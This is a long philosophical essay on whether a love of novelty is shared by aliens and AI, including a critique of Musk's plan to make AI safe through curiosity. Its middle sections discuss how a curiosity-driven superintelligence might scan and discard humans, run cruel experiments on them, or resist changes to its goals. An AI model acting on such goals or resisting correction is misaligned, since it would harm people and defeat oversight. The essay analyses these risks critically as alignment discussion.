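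Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, listed ten possible reasons why we are unaware of aliens. One is that they know we are here and don't care. He considered this likely but very unpopular, because people like to feel important. He preferred the idea that they are discreetly studying us. He argued that humans will certainly catalogue the living systems of the Galaxy as soon as they can, and he saw no reason why aliens should do less.

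This argument only works if aliens share our interest in living things, which is part of what we want to find out. In the same paper, Ball criticises his colleagues for holding the "Mirror View", in which aliens are about as advanced as we are and would like to talk. His own aliens are far more advanced, but he still assumes their motives resemble ours.

Ball's explanation for the aliens' silence has a similar weakness. He cites Kuiper and Morris's suggestion that full contact would end our own development, because aliens could teach us almost everything. Ball says he would rather discover something new than be a pupil forever. Many scientists would agree, but aliens would stay silent for that reason only if they understood the pleasure of discovery and cared whether we had it.

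Aliens could have a more practical reason to leave us alone. In the interdict hypothesis, a later version of the zoo hypothesis, Martyn Fogg suggested that advanced civilisations value information above everything else. If they revealed themselves, our culture would start to resemble theirs and they would learn less from it. Aliens could reason this way without finding humans appealing, as long as they had a use for what they learned. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* objects that this may not be enough to motivate an effort across the whole Galaxy, and adds that aliens would also be watching in case we became dangerous. But they could watch for danger without being interested in us.

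The zoo hypothesis also requires every civilisation within reach to follow the same rule against contacting us. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of following it, the chance that none contacts us is 90 per cent with ten civilisations, but about one in 23,000 with a thousand. The number of civilisations may well be large if life is common. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), which discusses a paper by Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, notes that if life had begun separately on another world in our solar system, we could conclude that the Galaxy has billions of worlds with life. A single powerful civilisation might enforce the rule on the rest, but the zoo would then reflect only that civilisation's interests.

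Silence cannot settle whether aliens are hiding, indifferent or absent. Ball predicted that we would never find aliens who did not want to be found, and we would also expect silence if aliens were indifferent or absent. Someone who initially thought the three equally likely should therefore still think so after centuries of hearing nothing.

### After two billion years

Any civilisation we encounter is likely to be much older than ours. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* cites an estimate that the typical potentially habitable planet in the Galaxy is about two billion years older than Earth. Dick expects many old civilisations to have replaced their biological members with machines, because a society that keeps improving its intelligence will eventually reach the limits of biological brains.

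A mind that valued novelty for its own sake would have reason to preserve that value when it modified itself. A species that builds its successors might not preserve it, because different groups could build the machines for different purposes. An engineer who wanted a machine to run power stations, for example, would give it only as much curiosity as the job required. If such machines took over, the civilisation would probably go on gathering information, since that would help them achieve their goals, but there might be nobody left who enjoyed it. Machines that began as copies of the original species, or learned from its culture, would be more likely to inherit its tastes.

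Lupisella is more hopeful in *Cosmocultural Evolution*. He thinks culture may be starting to break free of its biological origins, and he looks forward to a universe in which moral and creative pursuits largely drive evolution. But he offers this as a long-term worldview, and a culture free of biology could equally well drop the interests that biology gave it.

A civilisation might also stop changing. Swartz notes that most of human history was much the same from one millennium to the next, and he speculates that some isolated societies might have stayed as they were for tens of thousands of years, or for ever, if outsiders had not arrived. But slow technological change is poor evidence of a lack of interest, since people without farms or metal tools painted caves, told stories and settled Australia.

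Even a tiny risk of losing interest in novelty matters over a very long time. Suppose a civilisation has a one in a million chance each century of losing its taste for novelty permanently. Over two billion years, or 20 million centuries, its chance of keeping that taste throughout is only about one in 500 million. If it were instead as likely to regain the taste as to lose it, it would have the taste about half the time. Living things might regain it, because their young still have to learn about the world. A machine that had lost it and protected its goals from change would resist regaining it.

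Minsky accepted that his arguments might apply only to an early stage, when minds are still concerned with survival, communication and controlling the physical world. He thought we might be unable to sympathise with what older minds considered important, but hoped we could still talk to them about how they kept track of space and time, which even they would have to use efficiently.

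## Whether a curious mind would value humanity

A mind far more capable than ours might keep us around if it found us interesting. Elon Musk based a plan for AI safety on this idea when he launched xAI in 2023. In an online discussion that July, he said he thought the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than people.

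The blogger Scott Alexander criticises the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) and quotes another of Musk's reasons for it. Anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and Musk hoped that curiosity would make that decision unnecessary.

Musk gave a longer version of the argument to Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026). He expected humans eventually to have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence and doubted they could stay in charge of AI. But he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. He called Mars boring because it is a bunch of rocks. In his view, killing everyone would give the AI a tiny number of extra, identical robots, but it would lose the information that humanity contains. He called all this a matter of probability, not certainty.

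The argument has four premises.

1. The AI values what is interesting for its own sake.
2. It finds humans interesting.
3. It finds them more interesting than anything else it could make from the same resources.
4. Its interest leads it to preserve humans and let them flourish.

Musk's argument requires all four claims to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent.

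### Giving an AI the right curiosity

Musk plans to build curiosity into AI, so he doesn't need every mind to be curious. He would probably have to build it in. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would by default investigate the world without being fascinated by it, much as chess programs win without feeling any drive to win.

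Training an AI to find the truth might not make it value the truth as an end. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and that nobody would have wanted the communist ones to grow more powerful. Musk replied that those physicists were stuck in a system they couldn't escape, and that nobody can fool physics, since a rocket with a design error blows up. That is a good reason to expect a capable AI to be truthful with itself about rockets, but a paperclip maximiser would also need working rockets, and it would value truth only as a means of making paperclips.

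Musk also argued that understanding the universe requires intelligence and probably consciousness, so an AI with that mission would want to spread both. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Musk himself expects AIs to be conscious and more intelligent than people. Such an AI could spread intelligence and consciousness without any humans.

Alexander's main doubt about the first premise is whether engineers could instil the curiosity they had in mind. Training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever it acts curious. It uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. It could still have learned any of these goals:

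- to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it might destroy the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was left
- to learn about things that already exist, in which case it might stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters
- to observe as much complexity as possible, in the sense used in information theory, in which case it might replace people with random noise.

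The third goal is the noisy TV problem on a larger scale. The first comes from confusing a wish to know everything with a wish to keep learning. Suppose the world contains 100 facts and the AI knows 60. If it wants to know as large a share as possible, it can reach 100 per cent by destroying whatever the other 40 are about. If it instead gets a point for each new fact it learns, it would lose the chance to earn 40 points by destroying those things.

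Mowshowitz accuses Musk of mixing up two goals in a similar way, because Musk sometimes talks about understanding the universe and sometimes about seeing interesting things. An AI that only wanted to understand the universe could most easily predict humanity's future by preventing humanity from developing any further.

An engineer who chose the second goal would still have to decide what counts as interesting. People disagree about that too, so Musk would have to choose whose curiosity to use, just as he would have had to choose whose morality to use.

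Alexander thinks it would be safer to build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose own goal was curiosity would have no reason to stop, and Everitt and colleagues' result suggests it would have a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal.

### Fascinated at first

If the training worked and the AI wanted to keep learning, it would probably find people interesting at first. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose theory ties interest to compression progress, predicted in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. He also expects them to want to understand their human origins. Even Alexander would like to think that humans are objectively more interesting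 than moon rocks, since we are harder to predict and can do more complicated things.

The AI might be interested in the wrong parts of us, though. Alexander imagines it discovering that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and that their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

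Musk has himself suggested that aliens may not have contacted us because humans are too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to the American magazine *Tablet* that December, reports this as one of his possible explanations. If aliens could find us uninteresting, so could an AI far more intelligent than we are.

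The AI's interest might also fade. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes set up colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. He suspects that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might be more interested in intelligent lizards.

Schmidhuber expects this too, as his theory implies. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that AIs will be fascinated by life at first but lose interest once they understand it, as anyone does with a subject. From then on, they will learn most from one another. He expects them to leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and to have little to do with humans.

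This doesn't worry him, because he thinks we should fear only those who share our goals and therefore compete with us. Frogs are mostly interested in other frogs, and people are much cleverer but have no wish to exterminate them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says the same about ants, which are still everywhere even though most people find them rather dull.

Schmidhuber's forecast is less reassuring about curiosity than his critics suggest. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by humanity and protective of it by default. They reply that an AI seeking simple explanations would do much better with machines like Yudkowsky's encryption device than by talking to people. But in the 2017 interview, Schmidhuber relies on curiosity to protect people only in the early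 years. After that, he expects people to survive because the AIs will have gone elsewhere and will want nothing from them.

Frogs are a poor example of how safe that would be. About two fifths of amphibian species are at risk of extinction, largely because people have cleared or drained their habitats. Schmidhuber admits that humans have wiped out many species by accident. AIs that moved into space for sunlight could accidentally wipe us out too, by collecting it between the Sun and the Earth.

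### More interesting than what?

When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that the AI could turn us into something more interesting. Mowshowitz makes this his main objection to the third premise. An AI that wanted to maximize interestingness would compare humans with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy, rather than with rocks. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI might build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds would not be human.

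Musk's best reply was that an AI should care about scope as well as scale. He argued that one more copy of a robot would add almost nothing to what the AI could learn, whereas humanity is the only thing of its kind. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, and Mowshowitz asked why it wouldn't make its robots different from one another.

Who is right depends on how many different things the AI can think of. Suppose it has a billion equal shares of energy, roughly Schmidhuber's figure for how many times more sunlight there is in space than on Earth, and humans need one share to live on. Suppose also that spending n shares on one kind of robot gives the AI √n units of interest, so each share adds less than the last. Taking the humans' share would let the AI make slightly more of something else. The table shows how many units of interest humans would need to provide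 for the AI to leave them their share.

| Kinds of robot the AI can think of | Shares spent on each kind | Interest humans must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.000016 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.0005 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| More than 1 billion | 1 at most | 1 |

If the AI had only one robot design, it should keep humans even if it found them almost completely boring. Even with Patel's million varieties of robot, humans would need to be only about a sixtieth as interesting as a new kind of robot. Musk's argument is stronger in these cases than his remark about rocks suggests. But if the AI could think of more kinds of thing than it had energy to make, humans would have to be at least as interesting as the next kind of thing it would make instead.

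A mind much more inventive than ours might well have a list that long. The length would also depend on how finely the AI distinguished between kinds of things.

### An unfinished history

The strongest case for keeping humans is that a living society, unlike a book or a crystal, keeps producing new things to learn about. In a thousand years, people will have invented new languages, machines, religions and kinds of music, each influencing the others. Small accidents can have large effects in human affairs, so even a very capable mind might have to wait and see what people did. It would then have a reason to stay interested, because there would always be more to learn.

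Destroying humanity would also be irreversible. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that people will one day do something worth 1,000 units to it, and leaving them alone uses 5 units. The expected benefit is 10 units, so it should leave them alone even though it will probably learn nothing. It can still reverse that choice if it later decides that people are a waste of energy. Musk seems to have had something like this in mind in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample that is still evolving.

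Alexander replies that the AI could keep the sample without keeping the people. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan every human, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations. Most of these would be crude, like the citizens in the video game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. If a scan let the AI recover nine tenths of what it might learn from real people, keeping them alive would be worth only 1 more unit on average and would still use 5.

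Whether a scan would be enough depends on what the AI was curious about. A geneticist studying how inheritance works can use almost any fruit flies, but a biographer wants to know about one particular person and would have no use for someone similar. An AI with the geneticist's kind of curiosity could replace us with a simulation. That wouldn't satisfy an AI with the biographer's kind, because even a simulation that began with perfect scans would soon diverge from what the real people would have done, through the same small accidents that make them hard to predict. Such an AI might even keep out of sight to avoid influencing events, like the aliens in the zoo hypothesis.

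None of the five formal measures of interest ranks real history above simulated history. For example, an agent that wants compression progress gains as much from a regularity in a simulated city as from the same regularity in a real one. So the best defence of Musk's argument needs an AI with a special attachment to the history that actually happened. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about its history in particular, and note that it could preserve the past by keeping our brains in amber or recording how our atoms were once arranged.

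### Interest without kindness

Even a permanent interest in living people would not guarantee them good lives. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies. The AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. Shin was reminded of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story in which a computer has killed all but five people, whom it tortures for ever.

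An AI that wanted to be surprised would arguably have a good reason not to keep people in tanks, because someone with freedom, health, education and spare time can do far more unexpected things. But that isn't a reason to let everyone prosper. An AI with a thousand human settlements would learn more by giving each of them different conditions than by making all of them rich, and some of those conditions would be terrible.

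Musk himself uses chimpanzees as an analogy for the future. When Patel remarked that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead. Chimpanzees are still endangered, and curiosity alone does not explain the protection they have. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees after years of pressure from people who cared about the animals, even though there was still more to learn from such research. A value other than curiosity protected the chimpanzees by limiting what curious people could do to them.

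Another of Musk's theories shows the same difficulty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* reports his view that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end any version that is boring, so the most important thing is not to be boring. If he is right, we already depend on a powerful mind finding us interesting, and that mind has allowed plagues, famines and two world wars and would end our simulation if we became boring.

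Since then, Musk has offered reasons to keep humans that have nothing to do with how interesting they are. In the *Tablet* interview, he argued that people could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence turned out to be fragile, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. That would make humans useful to an AI, but only until it had a better safeguard. He also proposed a different goal for AI: to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to another Huxiu translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). An AI with that goal would have a reason to protect people even if it found them boring. But someone would have to decide what counts as freedom and how to weigh one person's against another's, which is the kind of choice that a goal of curiosity was meant to avoid.

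## Whether a value has to be shared to matter

It isn't obvious that a value is worth more when more minds hold it, but we assume this if we judge our love of novelty by how widely it is shared. If other minds would be indifferent to what fascinates us, that love may look like a local habit that we have no good reason to press on the future. If every intelligent mind shared it, we might think it was good in some deeper sense.

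### What every agent needs

Almost every agent needs energy, but that doesn't make energy good in itself. A star that nobody will ever see or use releases a vast amount of energy, and few people would think this makes the universe better. The same goes for information. A surgeon and a torturer both work more effectively if they know anatomy. They would both want this knowledge because it is useful, which doesn't show that it has any worth apart from its uses.

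Even if every civilisation valued something as an end, that wouldn't be enough to make it good. Hostility to outsiders may have helped groups of our ancestors to compete, and competition could produce the same hostility on other planets. If we learned that every species in the Galaxy enjoyed humiliating its neighbours, we wouldn't conclude that humiliation was good. A value can also be good when hardly anyone shares it. Two parents aren't mistaken to care whether their daughter learns to swim, even if nobody else cares much.

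### When agreement is evidence

Agreement might still be evidence of worth, depending on what makes something valuable. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and considered judgements. If realism is right, an endlessly repetitive life could be a poor one even if nobody minded it. If only humans valued novelty, they might then have noticed a truth that other species missed, or they might be mistaken.

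A realist could treat agreement between civilisations about a value as evidence that the value is real. If ten civilisations that had never been in contact all believed in electrons, we would take that as a good sign that electrons exist. But the comparison works only if the best explanation of the agreement has to mention the thing they agree on. Street notes that to explain why it helped our ancestors to recognise fires and cliffs, we have to say that fires could burn them and that they could fall off cliffs. To explain why it helped them to dislike repetition, we can say that animals that tried new places found food that others missed, without adding that repetition is bad.

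Suppose a practical need to explore gives each of ten civilisations a 90 per cent chance of disliking repetition, whether or not repetition is bad. The chance that all ten dislike it is then about 35 per cent in either case, so their agreement is no evidence that repetition is bad. Now suppose there is no such need, but if repetition is bad, that raises each civilisation's chance of disliking it from 50 to 60 per cent. Agreement among all ten would then be about six times as likely if repetition were bad as if it weren't.

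So a realist should look for a taste for novelty that usefulness can't explain. Living aliens that kept seeking novelty after they had nothing left to gain from it wouldn't be enough, because evolution can make creatures value for its own sake something that was once only useful. Machines would be stronger evidence if they thought about how to live and decided to keep trying new things, even though they already had everything they wanted and nobody had built or trained them to be curious. Nobody has observed anything like this.

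### Street's dilemma

Street thinks evolution is a problem for realism even if we consider only humans. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value, though indirectly, through simpler tendencies we share with other animals. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care about our own survival only as far as it helped the community.

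A realist has to say how this influence relates to the truth about value. One option is that there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. On this view, we would have arrived at the truth only by extraordinary luck, so most of our values are probably wrong. Careful reflection can't correct them, because we can only test some of our values against others, which have the same origin.

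The other option is to say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that a better one is that value judgements evolved because they prompted useful responses to situations, whether or not the judgements were true. A Venus flytrap benefits from snapping shut when an insect lands on it, and people can similarly benefit from judging that they should return a favour. Boredom fits this pattern well, since it gets an animal to leave when it has little more to learn.

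One critic argues that Street misdescribes her realist opponents, because leading realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed only that value is independent of our beliefs and judgements about it, not that it is independent of raw feelings like pain. A realist of this kind could say that boredom is bad for anyone who feels it, and that a mind that never feels it has no boredom to avoid. On that view, a value could be real even if it depended on feelings that only humans have.

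### Value from a standpoint

Street prefers the view that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In her words, "Before life began, nothing was valuable." One version of this view is constructivism, which says that you have a reason to do something if you would still think so after testing your values against one another and against the facts. For a constructivist, then, a value that only humans hold gives humans reasons even if aliens would not share it.

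People can still be wrong about what they value. A woman might take a well-paid job repeating one simple task because she believes that money is all she wants from work, even though she has given up every hobby as soon as she mastered it and most admires explorers. If she thought about this carefully, she would probably conclude that she had a reason to turn the job down, so on this view she already has that reason.

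Under constructivism, we can't accuse a paperclip maximiser of making a mistake, only say that what it does is terrible by our standards. The same problem arises between people. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that people who need ever more complex entertainment would use far more energy than those who are happy with *Mario Kart*, and asked whether it would be fair to give each group half the energy and let the *Mario Kart* players enjoy theirs for longer. If novelty matters because people value it, the *Mario Kart* players have little reason to accept less than half for its sake.

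### Why a local value might need more protection

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human values. He imagines a mind with nearly all our values except boredom, which would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Since he doesn't expect other minds to acquire our kind of boredom on their own, he thinks we have to make sure it survives.

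He anticipates the objection that this is bigoted, and that a galaxy full of alien beings absorbed in their own projects would be fine. He answers that he would be delighted by a future full of people whose life stories he could never understand. But wanting a strange and varied future is itself a human value, and only some humans have it. A paperclip maximiser would do nothing to bring about such a future, and if our values disappeared, nobody would be left who wanted to restore them.

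Whether love of novelty is universal matters in practice, even if the answer doesn't settle what is good. If every mind came to love novelty as it grew more intelligent, the value would survive without our protection. If only humans love it, it will last only as long as we, or others who have inherited it from us, can act on it. In the discussion that followed the essay, a participant who was apparently Yudkowsky gave evolved aliens a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and a paperclip maximiser a low one.

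How much value we would lose by losing boredom depends on how different goods combine. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) revisits the fragility of a very good future and considers value as the product of several factors. For example, we could score a future from 0 to 1 on each of happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, then multiply the scores.

| Future | Average of the five scores | Product of the five scores |
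|---|---|---|
| Perfect except that it has no variety | 0.8 | 0 |
| Perfect except for a score of 0.5 on variety | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on everything | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Yudkowsky's claim about boredom depends on values combining almost by multiplication, so that losing one destroys nearly all the value. That seems too strong. Most people would probably rather have a galaxy of people happily reliving the best day of their lives than an empty one, even if they thought the repetition a dreadful waste.

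Another reader found a counterexample in Yudkowsky's own story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet aliens who eat their own children. The humans desperately want to save the children, even though the aliens' values did not come from human ones. A future without human values could therefore contain a good deal that we would care about, at least if it contained beings who could be happy or suffer.

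### Do people value novelty as an end?

Craving novelty isn't the same as valuing it. Someone who watches videos on their phone until two in the morning, always hoping the next one will be better, may wish they didn't have the craving. Geana's students gave up money to escape the boredom of a game they could learn nothing from. But people also pay to avoid toothache, and they don't usually count painless teeth among the things that make life worth living.

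In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams considered what boredom would do to an endless life. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek, and the opera Leoš Janáček based on it, in which an elixir has kept a woman at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses to take any more of the elixir.

Williams thought people have reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Wanting lunch doesn't give them such a reason, because most people want it only on the assumption that they will be alive. Someone whose character never changed would eventually have done everything that a person of that character could care about. If their character changed enough to give them new things to care about, it isn't clear why they should now look forward to that later life.

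On this account, the woman is bored because she has stopped caring about anything new, even though the world changed enormously in three hundred years. Williams described this sort of boredom as "a reaction almost perceptual in character" to how poor a person's relation to their surroundings has become. He thought that removing this reaction and changing nothing else would make her less aware of her situation without improving it.

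Many philosophers think Williams was too pessimistic, because some pleasures can be repeated. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly argued that strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they needn't keep getting worse. A more recent reading of Williams defends only the weaker claim that a few people might have the right psychology to enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

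Imagine someone who rotates through 180 favourite activities, one a day, for a million years. Each comes round about twice a year, by which time their appetite for it has fully recovered. They are never bored, but after the first six months they never do anything new. If you think something has gone wrong with this life, you value novelty itself. If it sounds fine to you, you may want novelty mainly because it prevents boredom.

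### Happy, meaningful or interesting

In 2020, the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, the philosopher Lorraine Besser and colleagues reported surveys that asked people in nine countries a more ordinary version of this question: which of three lives would they choose if they could have only one? One was what the researchers called a psychologically rich life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things.

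| Kind of life | Share choosing it, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Happy | about 50 to 70 per cent |
| Meaningful | about 14 to 39 per cent |
| Psychologically rich | about 7 to 17 per cent |

People in the United States and South Korea were asked what they most regretted and how their lives would have been better without it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

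These figures suggest that some people value an interesting life as an end, and would even put it ahead of happiness. They don't show that everyone else is indifferent to it, because a person who can choose only one life may pick happiness and still want the others. Survey respondents also don't have to live with their choice, so someone who chooses an interesting life may feel differently about it after a hardship such as a shipwreck.

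### Bliss without events

An essay posted online in 2026 makes the bolder claim that most people care about how interesting the world is even when they won't be living in it. It starts from Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that, if we judge populations by their total well-being, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The essay suggests that people recoil from the huge population because Parfit's description makes it sound monotonous. To separate monotony from low well-being, it describes four worlds.

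| | Little happens | A great deal happens |
|---|---|---|
| **High average happiness** | 100,000 monks in permanent meditative bliss | The small, healthy and cultured island society of Aldous Huxley's novel *Island* |
| **Average happiness barely above zero** | Trillions of people living the same mildly pleasant life | Trillions of people in a galaxy with great art and intrigue, but also war and slavery |

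The essay predicts that most people would rather the violent galaxy existed than the blissful monks, even if they wouldn't want to live there. It offers no survey evidence, and the galaxy has far more people as well as more variety. Even if each monk had a thousand times the well-being of the average person in the galaxy, the galaxy's ten trillion people would have 100,000 times the monks' total well-being. Someone who cared only about total well-being would therefore also choose the galaxy, even if it were dull.

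The two worlds in the bottom row make a fairer comparison, since they have similar populations and the same average happiness, but the varied world has slaves and the monotonous one doesn't. To isolate interest, we would need two worlds in which everyone was equally happy but only one had any variety. Many people would probably prefer the varied world, and that preference would be hard to explain if they cared only about happiness.

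The essay admits that interestingness is "a luxury good". A person in a torture chamber would rather sit in a comfortable chair with a cup of cocoa than have an interesting torturer. During a lonely period in his early twenties, the author read Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a government has engineered away both suffering and depth, and thought that life there sounded nice.

Some people in pain can't think about anything except relief, but this shows what is urgent to them rather than what is valuable in itself. A drowning man wants air more than he wants to see his children grow up, although he wants air only as a means to staying alive. Similarly, people in pain may still value an interesting life, and may return to it when the pain stops.

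### Whether interest could justify suffering

If interesting worlds are better, it may seem that we should tolerate or even create some misery to make the world more interesting. The 2026 essay comes close to accepting this. It opposes proposals to abolish suffering because they would also end tragedy and blues music. It also argues that pointless suffering may be necessary, since without it we couldn't call any suffering meaningful.

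That last argument is weak. We can understand what pointless suffering would be without having any, just as we can understand what a nuclear war would be without having one. The blues are a better example, but people can go on enjoying the songs that already exist without more misery.

The essay is more convincing about fairness. Often one person suffers and another gets the interest, as when a comfortable reader enjoys a novel about the trenches. The essay insists that the world already has far too much suffering for the interest it produces, and that nobody should use the idea as an excuse. We can also ask whose interest counts. A climber who risks frostbite for an extraordinary view chose the risk and gets the view, while a slave whose rebellion would make a good story neither chose the suffering nor benefits from the story. If what matters is that people's own lives are interesting to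 them, the entertainment others get from the slave's misery doesn't count in its favor.

Valuing something also doesn't commit us to pursuing it no matter what harm it causes. People who value knowledge still forbid most experiments that would harm the subjects. The essay's table includes an island where life is both happy and interesting, so someone who values interestingness can aim for that.

### Whether interest is only pleasure or learning

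A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, will say that we value novelty because boredom is unpleasant. In that case, we could remove the capacity for boredom. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to turn ourselves into pure pleasure once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

The forum post *against against boredom* replies that removing boredom would serve our feelings but not our well-being, and that we don't need to edit it out of people because we can give them a world with plenty of interesting things to do. The first claim assumes that well-being is more than feeling, which a hedonist denies. Street's discussion of pain suggests a reply that doesn't need this assumption. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He no longer has any reason to stop the sensation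 for its own sake, but he should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk to do most of what matters to him. Similarly, a factory worker who took a pill against boredom might enjoy every shift and still have a reason to leave, if he had always wanted to see the Himalayas.

*Value is Fragile* describes two cases that help separate interest from both pleasure and learning. In one, a mind constantly feels that it has made an important discovery but never makes any. Most people would think it lacked what matters about discovery, even though it has all the pleasure. In the other, an unconscious machine makes real discoveries that nobody ever enjoys. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a machine is possible, but if it is, it learns a great deal and no one finds any of it interesting.

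Interest seems to be more than the enjoyment of real learning. Suppose we altered someone to take intense pleasure in Yudkowsky's encryption device, which keeps revealing new random keys to the same dull message. Every key would give them real, new information, and they would enjoy learning each one for ever. Few of us would want to become that person, or would call their life interesting.
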